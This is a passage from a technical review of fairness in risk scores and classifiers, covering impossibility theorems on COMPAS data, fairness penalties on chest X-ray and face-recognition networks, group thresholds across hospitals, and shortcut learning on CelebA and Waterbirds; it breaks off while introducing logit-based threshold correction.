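The first factor is 2.25 times as large in A as in B, so to make the error rates equal, the lender has to accept about 2.25 times as many defaults per repaid loan among B's approved applicants as among A's.

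The same trade-off arises in Broward. If a higher cut-off for black defendants gave them the same error rates as white defendants, about 384 fewer black defendants who did not reoffend would be rated higher-risk, and about 375 fewer black reoffenders would be. PPV would be 70% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. A judge who saw the rating but not the score would then have reason to treat a higher-risk rating as a weaker warning about a white defendant.

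Chouldechova writes that a court can resolve the conflict by accepting unequal FNRs, unequal FPRs or unequal PPVs. Keeping PPVs equal and matching the FPRs would require raising the FNR for black defendants to around 70%, which she calls a substantial drop in accuracy. She argues that accepting unequal PPVs may be the best choice in some cases, and different cut-offs for the two groups are one way to do it.

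The identity also helps in judging two technical disputes about the Broward figures. The first concerns the likelihood ratio, TPR / FPR, which is 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white ones. In the table, 63.0% of black defendants with a higher score reoffended, compared with 59.1% of white defendants. ProPublica mistakenly inferred from the ratios that the white defendants were more likely to reoffend. The ratio measures how much a rating should change an estimate of reoffending risk, and the estimate for black defendants starts from a higher base rate.

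The second concerns the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the two-year file left out people whom the journalists could not follow for two years, unless they had reoffended. It therefore contained 998 reoffenders too many. Removing them lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The FPR does not change, because it depends only on people who did not reoffend, and the FNR barely changes, so the racial gap in error rates remains. But if both error rates stay the same, the identity gives a PPV of about 52% for all defendants, down from 61%, which means that about half of higher-risk defendants reoffend, rather than six in ten.

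### The theorem about scores

Chouldechova's result concerns yes/no ratings. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar one for the scores themselves. They combined calibration within groups with two further conditions:

- **Balance for the positive class.** Truly positive people have the same average score in each group.
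- **Balance for the negative class.** Truly negative people have the same average score in each group.

The theorem is that all three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof takes a few lines. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of truly positive people. Let x be the average score of truly negative people and y the average score of truly positive people, both the same in each group because of the balance conditions. In the loan example, this gives one equation for each group:

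400x + 600y = 600 for A

600x + 400y = 400 for B

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone who will default scores 0 and everyone who will repay scores 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions. The averages in the example are far from balanced. Applicants who would repay average 0.72 in A and 0.58 in B, and those who would default average 0.43 in A and 0.28 in B.

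Neither exception helps much in practice. Courts cannot predict perfectly. Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but the simplest way to meet them is then to give everybody the same score, which is useless for making decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem covers any way of assigning risk, including a judge's own estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend which condition to give up.

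Group-specific thresholds do not change the scores, so a calibrated score stays calibrated. However, a positive decision no longer indicates the same minimum risk in each group.

### The cost in public safety

Corbett-Davies and colleagues asked what a court loses by equalising the groups. They measured a rule's value as the number of violent crimes it prevents by detaining people, minus a fixed amount c for each person detained. If c is 0.2, preventing one violent crime justifies detaining up to five people. Detaining a person with risk r adds r − c on average, so the best rule detains everyone whose risk is above c and nobody else. Because this calculation doesn't involve race, a single threshold maximises the measure.

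They then proved that the best rule under a fairness constraint uses a separate threshold for each group. When the constraint is equal detention rates, this is because the court does best by detaining the riskiest people in each group until it reaches the required share.

When false positive rates must be equal across groups, the best rule has one threshold within each group, because any rule that detains low-risk people while releasing high-risk people in the same group can be improved by swapping them. Suppose a rule detains 100 people with a 10% risk of violent offending and releases people in the same group with a 50% risk. Releasing the 100 frees 90 people who would not have offended. The court can then detain 180 people with a 50% risk, of whom 90 would not have offended, so the group's false positive rate stays the same. The swap raises the number of would-be violent offenders in detention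 from 10 to 90. The thresholds of different groups would coincide only by chance.

To estimate the cost, they used data on 3,377 black and white defendants from Broward and trained their own model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. The model did not use race, and adding it did not improve the predictions. Each rule detained 30% of defendants. They averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data, choosing thresholds on 70% of the records and measuring the outcome on the rest.

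| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal FPRs | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" means that the single threshold would have released the person. The increase in violent crime by released defendants is also measured relative to that threshold. The single threshold would detain 40% of black and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of black and 14% of white defendants. Equalising these false positive rates would increase violent crime by an estimated 7%.

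These estimates treat every detention as equally harmful. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that detaining a defendant who is the only carer for her children does more harm than detaining someone without children. The estimates also leave out long-term effects. The sample follows the selection rule that Barenstein criticised, so it probably contains too many violent reoffenders, though this should affect a percentage increase less than a count of crimes.

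### Keeping calibration and one error rate

A court might want to keep calibrated scores and equalise only the error rate that matters most. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) worked out when this is possible in *On Fairness and Calibration*. They defined error rates directly on the scores. The generalised FPR is the average score of truly negative people, and the generalised FNR is the average of one minus the score among truly positive people. In the loan example, group A has a generalised FPR of 0.425 and a generalised FNR of 0.283, and group B has the reverse.

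For calibrated scores, the two rates are tied together:

generalised FNR = (1 − p)/p × generalised FPR

If a risk score is calibrated within a group, its generalised false positive and false negative rates have a fixed ratio that depends on the group's base rate, so one cannot rise without the other. Two groups with different base rates can therefore match on one of these rates, or on one weighted sum of the two, but not on a second such measure unless prediction is perfect.

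If nobody can improve the scores of the group with the higher error rate, the two groups' error rates can be equalised only by making the other group's scores less informative. Pleiss and colleagues describe a procedure that replaces the scores of a random share of the better-predicted group with that group's base rate. Suppose B's generalised FNR were 0.35. To raise A's rate from 0.283 to 0.35, the lender would have to replace the scores of 57% of A's applicants with 0.6. The scores stay calibrated, because 60% of A's applicants do repay. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other calibrated solution has lower error rates.

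Sometimes even this is impossible. If the lender discarded every score in A, A's rate would rise only to 0.4, below B's actual rate of 0.425, so no calibrated solution exists.

The team found the same problem on the COMPAS data. To match the generalised FPR of black defendants, they would have needed scores for white defendants that were worse than giving everybody the base rate. On a dataset for predicting income, they could equalise the generalised FNRs of women and men, but the gap in FPRs grew. The constraint did little harm only on a heart disease dataset, where they compared middle-aged and older adults on a weighted sum of errors and the two groups had nearly matched from the start. They advise that it may be better to choose between calibration and equal error rates than to seek a compromise.

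*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes a rule that partly avoids the conflict by passing some cases to another process, such as a more careful human review. The rule chooses these cases so that the remaining people in each group have the same distribution of scores. A single cut-off then gives the groups equal PPVs, FPRs and FNRs among the remaining cases.

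The deferral method was tested on the COMPAS data in three versions, which deferred only white defendants, only black defendants, or an equal share of each. The equal share is the proportion of the two groups' score distributions that does not overlap. Chouldechova measured this at 24.5% in Broward County, which suggests that the equal-share version would leave about a quarter of cases undecided. The impossibility results still apply to the whole process, including the later review, so the method moves the conflict between fairness criteria to the deferred cases.

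### The case for one cut-off

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that a decision maker should estimate risk as accurately as possible and then treat people with similar risk alike. Group thresholds break this rule. If the detention threshold is 20% for black defendants and 10% for white ones, a court releases a black defendant with a 15% risk and detains a white defendant with the same risk. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe this as a general conflict between group fairness and individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. In the United States, explicit racial thresholds would probably face strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard of judicial review.

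The argument against equal error rates is statistical as well as moral, because a group's error rate depends on how risk is distributed within the group as well as on how the court treats people. Suppose that 20% of people in each of two groups will reoffend. In the first group, everybody has a 20% risk. In the second, half have a 5% risk and half have a 35% risk. With a threshold of 30%, the court detains nobody in the first group and half of the second. The false positive rates are 0% and 41%, even though the base rates are equal, the risk estimates are accurate and the threshold is the same for everybody. Economists call this infra-marginality.

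An error rate can improve without anyone receiving better treatment. If Broward's police had arrested another 1,000 black people who posed no risk and all received low scores, the false positive rate for black defendants would have fallen from 44.8% to 28.8%, but the 805 wrongly rated high risk would have been no better off.

This position does not always require the same cut-off for every group on a court's existing score. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high-risk score reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men. On such a score, a single cut-off labels women high-risk at a lower actual risk than men, and a higher cut-off for women would narrow this gap. Corbett-Davies and Goel favour correcting the risk estimates themselves and note that Wisconsin adopted separate risk tools for women and men. They also accept that one threshold is not always best. A lender might set different standards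 to improve the long-run distribution of wealth, and a university might do so because a diverse student body benefits all its students.

### The case that unequal errors are the harm

ProPublica argued that the probability of a mistaken rating is what matters for a defendant who will not reoffend. It was replying to Northpointe, which had called the error rates of no practical use to people working in criminal justice. A judge knows the rating and wants to know the outcome, so the relevant measure for a judge is PPV. For a defendant who will not reoffend, it is the FPR, which was 45% for black defendants and 23% for white ones.

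Chouldechova showed how the gap in error rates can lead to unequal punishment. If a higher-risk rating added twelve months to a sentence, the Broward error rates would mean that black defendants who do not reoffend serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who do not. Black reoffenders would serve 2.4 months more than white reoffenders. Longer criminal records explain only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

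A second argument is that a single cut-off on calibrated scores can itself discriminate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who favour a single threshold, give an example. Suppose 20% of black and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and the threshold for detention is 30%. The designer of the score uses prior arrests to divide black defendants into people with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores all individual information about white defendants and gives each of them a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated in both groups, yet the court detains some black defendants and no white ones. Redlining, in which lenders judged applicants only by their neighbourhood, similarly relied on leaving out individual information. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that anyone designed a risk score like this on purpose, but carelessness can have the same effect. They recommend inspecting how the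 score works, since the cause cannot be identified from calibration or error rates.

The records may also be biased, because courts want to know who will commit a crime but the data show only whom the police arrested. If 40% of each group reoffends, but the police catch three quarters of reoffenders in one group and half in the other, the recorded base rates are 30% and 20%. A score that is perfectly calibrated to arrests then overstates the difference between the groups. Chouldechova notes that police in the United States solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people without a new arrest may have reoffended.

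Biased records weaken the case for a single cut-off, because people with the same score may not pose the same risk. They also weaken the case for equal error rates, because some people counted as false positives did reoffend but were never caught. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think the problem is smaller for violent crime, where the racial mix of people arrested resembles the mix that victims report. Their own estimates of the trade-off therefore use violent crime, whereas ProPublica's main figures include lesser offences.

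### Levelling down

A court could match the false positive rates in Broward by levelling down, which means leaving black defendants' ratings as they are and giving higher-risk ratings to about 318 more white defendants who would not reoffend. This would not benefit any black defendant.

A court that equalises only one error rate can do so without treating either group more harshly. It can raise the cut-off for black defendants and leave the other alone, just as the lender could lower B's cut-off without refusing anyone in A. The public is then exposed to crimes by people whom the court would otherwise have detained. However, the solution that adds the least crime usually moves both cut-offs. Corbett-Davies and colleagues fix the number of detainees in their calculations, so for every high-risk person the court releases, it detains a low-risk one.

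Equalized odds offers less choice, because it holds every group to the accuracy of the worst-predicted one. This may matter less in Broward than elsewhere, because COMPAS ranked black and white defendants about equally well. When ProPublica compared pairs of defendants of the same race, the one who reoffended had the higher score in about 62% of cases for both races. If a court also requires calibrated scores, equalizing even one error rate unavoidably harms one group. Pleiss and colleagues' two main objections to their own procedure are that this harm is unavoidable and that it falls on people chosen at random.

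Hardt and colleagues defend the loss as an incentive to improve the worse predictions. Pleiss and colleagues share that goal and think better data or features for black defendants would be the most meaningful change in Broward. But the incentive works only if the decision maker bears the loss. A lender that refuses good customers loses profit, but when a court detains harmless people, they bear much of the loss.

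Corbett-Davies and colleagues instead suggest reducing errors, or the harm they do, for everyone by collecting more data, raising the threshold for detention in all groups, or replacing detention with supervision in the community. Raising the threshold has a mixed effect on equality. When the COMPAS cut-off rises from 5 to 8, the gap between the two FPRs shrinks from 21 percentage points to 11, but the ratio between them grows from about two to about three.

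## Chest X-rays and fairness penalties applied during training

The most common alternative to group thresholds is a fairness penalty applied during training. Researchers first tested such penalties on linear models and small networks, where the gap between groups on the training records predicts the gap on new cases reasonably well. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tried them on large networks that read chest X-rays and recognise faces, and found that they mostly failed.

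### Why the penalty has nothing to work on

With a fairness penalty, training minimises

average loss + α × gap

The loss measures how far the scores are from the true outcomes, the gap measures the difference between the groups, and α sets the weight of the gap. Training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, so Cherepanova and colleagues used an equalized odds penalty based on scores instead of yes/no decisions. For each group, the penalty adds up the scores of the truly negative people and divides by the size of the group, then takes the difference between the groups. It does the same with one minus the score for the truly positive people, and adds the two differences.

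Suppose a network has memorised the 2,000 records in the loan example and gives a score of 0.999 to everyone who repaid and 0.001 to everyone who defaulted. The first sum is 0.0004 in A and 0.0006 in B, and the second is 0.0006 in A and 0.0004 in B, so the whole penalty is 0.0004. A larger α doesn't help much, because the network can shrink the penalty further by becoming more confident about records it already gets right, which does nothing for new applicants.

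A penalty on the difference in average loss fails in the same way, since both groups' losses are close to zero. The same happens with min-max training, which at each step reduces the loss of the group with the higher loss, and with MinDiff, which penalises differences between the groups' score distributions.

A penalty for demographic parity avoids this problem, because the gap in selection rates remains even when the model fits the training data perfectly. The experiment's version, the disparate impact penalty, compares the groups' average scores. In the memorised loan records their ratio is 0.67, and the penalty still pushes it towards 1. The network can raise the ratio only by fitting the training data less closely, for example by raising the scores of some people in B who defaulted. This does not guarantee that selection rates will match on new applicants.

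### The CheXpert experiment

CheXpert is a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Cherepanova and colleagues trained on 80% of the 223,413 images with a recorded sex and age, validated on the other 20%, and tested on 234 separate images labelled by radiologists. They trained the best model on the CheXpert leaderboard with public code, a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ordinary photographs, to detect five conditions: an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), fluid in the lungs (oedema), consolidation, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) and fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion).

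The fairness measure was the difference in AUC, the area under the ROC curve, between men and women. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives the difference averaged over the five conditions.

| Method | Gap, training | Gap, validation | Gap, test |
|---|---|---|---|
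| No penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalized odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Disparate impact | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Min-max training | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.049 |
| Equal loss, on held-out images | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Equalized odds, on held-out images | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Disparate impact, on held-out images | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.054 |

Without any penalty, the network's average AUC on the training images was 0.950 for men and 0.953 for women, so there was almost no gap to penalise. For consolidation, the AUC was 0.996 for both on the training images, but 0.896 for men and 0.808 for women on the test images.

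In the last three rows, the team computed the penalty on the validation images, which the network had not memorised, but the test gap was still wider than with no penalty. They attribute this to the network overfitting the penalty too, since its millions of parameters let it satisfy the penalty on those particular images. A group threshold fitted on the same images is far less able to overfit because it changes only one number per group. The penalties were also poor proxies for the AUC gap, which grew slightly even on the validation images. Groups can have equal average losses but different AUCs. The equalized odds formula divides by the size of the whole group instead of the number of its negative or positive members, so when base rates differ, it isn't zero even if the error rates match.

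The test figures are weaker evidence than the mechanism. About 105 of the 234 test images show women, and the AUC for each condition depends on the few images that show it. On the roughly 44,700 validation images, the AUC gap between the sexes was below 0.012 for every method, including training without a penalty, so there was little gap to reduce. The experiment is also little evidence of whether the disparate impact penalty equalises selection rates, because the team reported AUCs but not selection rates.

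### Face recognition

The face experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The networks were trained on about 185,000 pictures of 9,177 people and then tested on matching new pictures of 1,000 other people. A ResNet-18 trained without a fairness penalty matched 93.2% of the men's pictures and 88.6% of the women's, although women made up more than half of the training set.

The network classified 97.7% of the men's training X-rays correctly and 94.7% of the women's, so an equal-loss penalty had a gap to reduce. At α = 0.5, the training accuracies were nearly equal, at 79.7% and 80.2%, but the test gap only fell from 4.6 percentage points to 4.3. At α = 1, training accuracy fell to about a third and the test gap was still 4.0 points. Computing the penalty on held-out X-rays narrowed the gap from 4.8 points to 4.3 at α = 0.5 but widened it to 6.0 at α = 1.

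A method designed for faces did worse. Face networks learn to separate different people's pictures by a fixed margin, and the team set a wider margin for women. With the larger ResNet-152 network, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 points to 1.4 on new pictures of people from the training set. On people the network had never seen, the gap rose from 4.2 points to 8.1, and women's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 85.7%.

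They also tried to remove information about sex from the network's internal features. Making men's features look like women's narrowed the accuracy gap from 4.6 points to 1.8, but by levelling down, as accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.7% for men and from 89.5% to 85.9% for women.

The crudest method, random label flipping, worked best. During training, the team randomly swapped the identity labels on 30% of the men's pictures. ResNet-18's accuracy on the test people fell by 0.8 points for men and rose by 0.8 points for women, which narrowed the gap between them to 3.0 points. On the X-rays, however, the method lowered AUC and had no consistent effect on the gap.

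### Closing one gap and opening another

Only the equal-loss penalty narrowed the test gap in the X-ray table. Its largest effect was on consolidation, where the AUC gap between men and women fell from 0.088 to 0.016, mostly because men's AUC dropped from 0.896 to 0.835. Women's AUC rose from 0.808 to 0.819. The differences between age groups grew for the same condition.

Cherepanova and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. A flexible network can satisfy a constraint on one trait by changing its decisions for a cluster of similar images, and those images may share another trait, such as age or skin tone. They found signs of it in face recognition as well. On a separate set of photographs with race labels, the network with the wider margin for women lost 4.6 points of accuracy on Asian faces, already the worst-recognised group, and 2.6 on Indian faces.

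When a model performs worse for one group, the trait that defines the group may also be the wrong one to correct for. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex did not help. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, which men and women had in different proportions. When researchers balanced the test images for drains and wires, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

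Alloula and colleagues simulated this situation in four datasets, including CheXpert, and trained 306 models with different definitions of the groups. Some definitions gave much better results than ordinary training, and others gave worse results. They tested training methods, but thresholds have the same problem. If drains cause the gap, a lower cut-off for women also changes decisions for women who have no drain.

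Cherepanova and colleagues left post-processing to future work. They measured fairness on X-rays with AUC, which could not have shown the effect of post-processing. AUC depends only on how a group's images rank against each other, and moving a threshold does not change that ranking.

Later studies of training methods are less discouraging. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, for *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, published in 2024 as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. For cardiomegaly, ordinary training left a 20-point gap in FNR between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Two methods closed the gap while keeping a similar AUC: GroupDRO, which gives most weight to the group with the highest loss, and DANN, which trains the network so that a second network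 cannot predict group membership from its features. One likely reason they worked is that the team stopped training once the worst group's AUC on validation images no longer improved, which limits memorisation.

When the networks predicted "No Finding", the label for a healthy X-ray, the ones with smaller error gaps between age groups had larger calibration gaps (a correlation of −0.85), as the impossibility theorems would suggest. The fairness gains also may not need elaborate methods. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) found that no method for helping the worst-off group did better than balancing the training data.

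### One threshold, unequal rates of missed disease

The worst mistake in screening is usually to call a sick patient healthy, which researchers call underdiagnosis. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that one such model's underdiagnosis rate differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review, describes a test by Glocker and colleagues in which a single threshold gave an overall FPR of 20%. For pleural effusion, TPR minus FPR was about 11% lower for Black patients than the average across groups.

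A gap like this can arise in two ways. The model may rank one group's images less well, which calls for a better model. Or it may rank both groups equally well but give one group lower scores overall, so that a shared threshold falls at a different point on each group's ROC curve. To separate the two, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, built 117 chest X-ray models from nine public image networks and 13 findings, and gave each model one threshold that caught 80% of the positive validation images.

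Within each of the two hospitals that recorded race, none of the 117 models showed a statistically significant race difference in AUC. FPR differed significantly by race for 107 models on the Boston data and 54 on the Stanford data. The median gap in FPR between the highest and lowest race groups was 12 false alarms per 100 healthy images in Boston and 6 in Stanford. When the team pooled all hospitals, 40 models showed a race difference in AUC, which suggests that some reported race gaps come from differences between hospitals.

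Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed disease. Among Boston patients under 40 without the finding, the median model raised a false alarm for 13% of Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% of white patients. Among those with the finding, it detected it in 50% of Hispanic or Latino patients and 70% of white patients. If the two groups have the same ROC curve, a lower threshold for Hispanic or Latino patients would give them the same rates as white patients. For every 1,000 Hispanic or Latino patients, 50 of whom have the disease, the lower threshold would detect 10 more cases and raise about 140 more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a false alarm harms the patient.

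The evidence is firmer for false alarms than for missed disease, because few patients have any given finding and no race difference in TPR was significant within either hospital. Lotfinia and colleagues also warn that a non-significant AUC difference doesn't prove that the rankings are equal. In Boston, a typical test could detect only gaps above about 0.08.

Changing how the image network was trained made little difference. The median race gap in FPR within hospitals was 0.096 when the network was first trained on race-balanced images and 0.093 when its weights were random and untrained. However, AUC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models, and thresholds alone cannot close those gaps.

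The objection about unequal base rates raised over criminal risk scores also applies to chest X-rays. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* accepts that error rates cannot all match when base rates differ. It argues that equal underdiagnosis rates are still desirable, because patients in the group with more missed disease are worse off whatever the cause.

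### What moving the thresholds repairs

Gao, Hao and Zhou (2024) tested group thresholds on CheXpert in *FairREAD*. They divided patients into eight groups by sex, race (white or not) and age (under 60 or not). Their method, also called FairREAD, removes demographic information from the image features, adds it back in a controlled way, and then sets each group's threshold where that group's TPR and true negative rate are closest to each other. Under this rule, groups with the same ROC curve have the same error rates.

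Gao and colleagues then kept the trained networks fixed and changed only the thresholds. With a shared cut-off of 0.5, the largest gap between groups in either error rate averaged 37.7 percentage points over four conditions. With group thresholds, it averaged 12.9 points. Accuracy fell from 87.1% to 73.6%, but the higher figure is misleading because most images were healthy and the networks called almost every image healthy at 0.5. Some of the improvement probably comes from lowering the cut-off rather than from setting it separately for each group. The comparison can't separate these effects because it didn't include a lower cut-off shared by all groups. They also fitted the thresholds on the training images, where a network's scores are more accurate than on new images, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

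Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, studied rare findings, where missed disease is most common. They set one threshold for each rare finding, rather than one per group, to catch as many cases as possible in the worst-off group while keeping at least 5% of alerts correct on the validation data. The comparison thresholds maximised the F1 score, which balances TPR against PPV. They applied both sets of thresholds to the same scores on 78,946 test images from Boston.

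| Rare findings in MIMIC-CXR | F1 thresholds | Thresholds for the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, all patients | 86.6% | 74.1% |
| Missed, worst-off sex | 91.2% | 79.5% |
| Missed, worst-off age group | 98.3% | 87.3% |
| Missed, worst-off race group | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Missed, worst-off insurance group | 90.2% | 81.9% |
| Alerts per 100 studies | 6.4 | 19.3 |

After the change, the model missed less disease in every group but raised three times as many alerts. The worst-off race group fell further behind the average, from 8 points to 14. A shared threshold can reduce missed cases in every group and still leave the gap between groups or widen it, which is the reason for setting a threshold for each group. Training with GroupDRO did not help on these data. With F1 thresholds, it missed 88.8% of rare findings, compared with 85.9% for ordinary training.

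Thresholds can also be set for groups that aren't demographic. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that using a separate threshold for each X-ray view (whether the beam passes through the patient from front to back or back to front) reduced a race gap in underdiagnosis. This method doesn't use the patient's race, so it avoids one of the main objections to group thresholds.

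### Taking the thresholds to another hospital

A hospital that buys a model usually gets thresholds chosen on other patients. Gao and colleagues tested their Stanford models on the Boston images and do not report refitting the thresholds. The "ordinary" network in the table also had group thresholds, but no other fairness method. The error gap is again the largest difference between groups in either error rate.

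| Condition and network | AUC, Stanford | AUC, Boston | Error gap, Stanford | Error gap, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly, ordinary | 0.853 | 0.787 | 17.6 points | 47.1 points |
| Cardiomegaly, FairREAD | 0.880 | 0.790 | 11.3 points | 37.8 points |
| Pleural effusion, ordinary | 0.888 | 0.904 | 7.9 points | 30.4 points |
| Pleural effusion, FairREAD | 0.901 | 0.911 | 7.7 points | 16.6 points |

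For pleural effusion, the networks had a slightly higher AUC on the Boston images than on the Stanford ones, yet the error gap doubled for FairREAD and almost quadrupled for the ordinary network. A good AUC at a new hospital therefore doesn't show that the thresholds still fit. The AUC gap between groups also grew, so the thresholds don't fully explain the larger error gap. Small groups also inflate a measure that takes the largest of many differences.

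Fairness achieved through training methods doesn't reliably carry over to new sites either. Yang and colleagues compared each network's fairness on the Boston data with its fairness on data from elsewhere, for 16 combinations of condition and trait. In five, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the link was weak. One network trained on the Stanford data misclassified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate on that data, but in Boston the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Choosing the network whose features revealed least about the patients' demographics gave better fairness at new sites than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap at the training site.

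The Boston results suggest that hospitals differ in more than base rates. If they differed only in base rates, the thresholds would carry over, as *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* implies. The obvious remedy is to refit the thresholds on local patients. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* refit the thresholds of a commercial tool developed for adults, which improved its performance on children, especially younger ones.

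Refitting needs many patients in each group and local images with reliable diagnoses, which are expensive and often arrive late. The Stanford data that Gao and colleagues used contained only 31 images of Native American patients, so they merged everyone who was not white into one group. Several images of one patient also provide less information than the same number of images from different patients. When Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels so that only chance could separate the groups, a test that treated images as independent still found a statistically significant difference in FPR 52% of the time, compared with 5% for a test that counted patients. A hospital that treated images as independent could set different thresholds for groups that do not differ.

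## Hair colour, bird photographs and threshold correction on overfit networks

Researchers who study how memorisation affects group differences often use two sets of photographs, one of celebrities and one of birds. In both, a network can label most of the training pictures correctly by using a shortcut instead of the feature it should recognise. The shortcut gives the wrong label for a small group of pictures, and the error rate in that group shows how heavily the network depends on the shortcut.

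### Two tasks with a shortcut

In the first task, the network decides whether a person in a CelebA photograph has blond hair, and the sensitive trait is sex. About 15% of the people are blond, and only 6% of those are men. The training set of 162,770 pictures contains 1,387 blond men (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021, *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*). That is less than 1% of the total, so a network that linked blond hair to women and missed every blond man would lose less than one percentage point of overall accuracy.

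The second task, Waterbirds, uses artificial pictures made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The background is either water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a forest), and it usually matches the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. The background takes the place of the sensitive trait, so unequal error rates harm nobody, but the statistical problem is the same as in CelebA. In the validation and test pictures, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough pictures of the rare combinations to measure their error rates.

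Each task has four groups, one for each combination of label and trait, and the worst-group error is the highest of the four error rates. In CelebA, the worst group is blond men. Misclassifying a blond man is a false negative, so the worst-group error equals the false negative rate for men.

### Why larger networks did worse

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, varied model size on both tasks. For CelebA, they trained image networks of increasing width. For Waterbirds, they passed each picture through a fixed pretrained network and fitted a logistic regression to as many as 10,000 random features of its output. With ordinary training, larger models had lower average error, down to 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds. But at every size, the worst-group error stayed above 50% on CelebA and around 44%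 on Waterbirds.

They then tried reweighting, a standard remedy that divides each picture's loss by its group's share of the training set, so that all four groups count equally. Reweighting helped small models far more than large ones.

| Worst-group test error with reweighting | Best small model | Models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

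The small models made mistakes on the training pictures, with a worst-group training error of 12.4% on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds. The large models fitted every training picture, so the extra weight on blond men multiplied a loss already close to zero.

This explains why reweighting stops working, but not why the large models rely on the shortcut. Many functions fit the training pictures perfectly, and some recognise blond hair on men. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the functions that memorise the fewest examples.

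They tested the idea on 3,000 artificial records, each with a noisy true signal and a shortcut signal that had little noise but agreed with the label in only 90% of records. By a rough count, the best rule that uses only the true signal gets about 16% of records wrong, so a model that follows it has to memorise about 480 records to reach zero training error. A model that follows the shortcut has to memorise only the 300 records where the shortcut is misleading. Large models did follow the shortcut, and their worst-group error levelled off at around 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model.

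When the shortcut agreed with the label in only half of the records, a model that followed it would have had to memorise 1,500 of them. Large models then had a lower worst-group error than every small one. Increasing model size also stopped being harmful when the team replaced the shortcut with noise. For a simplified linear model, they proved that if at most one record in 2,001 contradicts the shortcut, a large enough model can get at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, while a small one can keep this error below a quarter.

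By this argument, removing the records that favour the shortcut should help. Sagawa and colleagues discarded pictures at random until every group was as small as the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training set and 4.6% of Waterbirds. A large network trained on the remaining CelebA pictures had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model, but its average error was 11.1%, more than twice that of ordinary training on all the pictures. A strong penalty on large weights also improved the large reweighted models, because it stopped them from fitting every picture.

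### Shifted scores and separate cut-offs

These remedies all change how the network learns. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, asked whether that is necessary. They trained large networks normally and then looked for the part that causes the high worst-group error.

Most of a network's layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to give a logit, which is then converted into a probability, the score s. The logit equals log(s / (1 − s)), so a score of 1/2 corresponds to a logit of 0.

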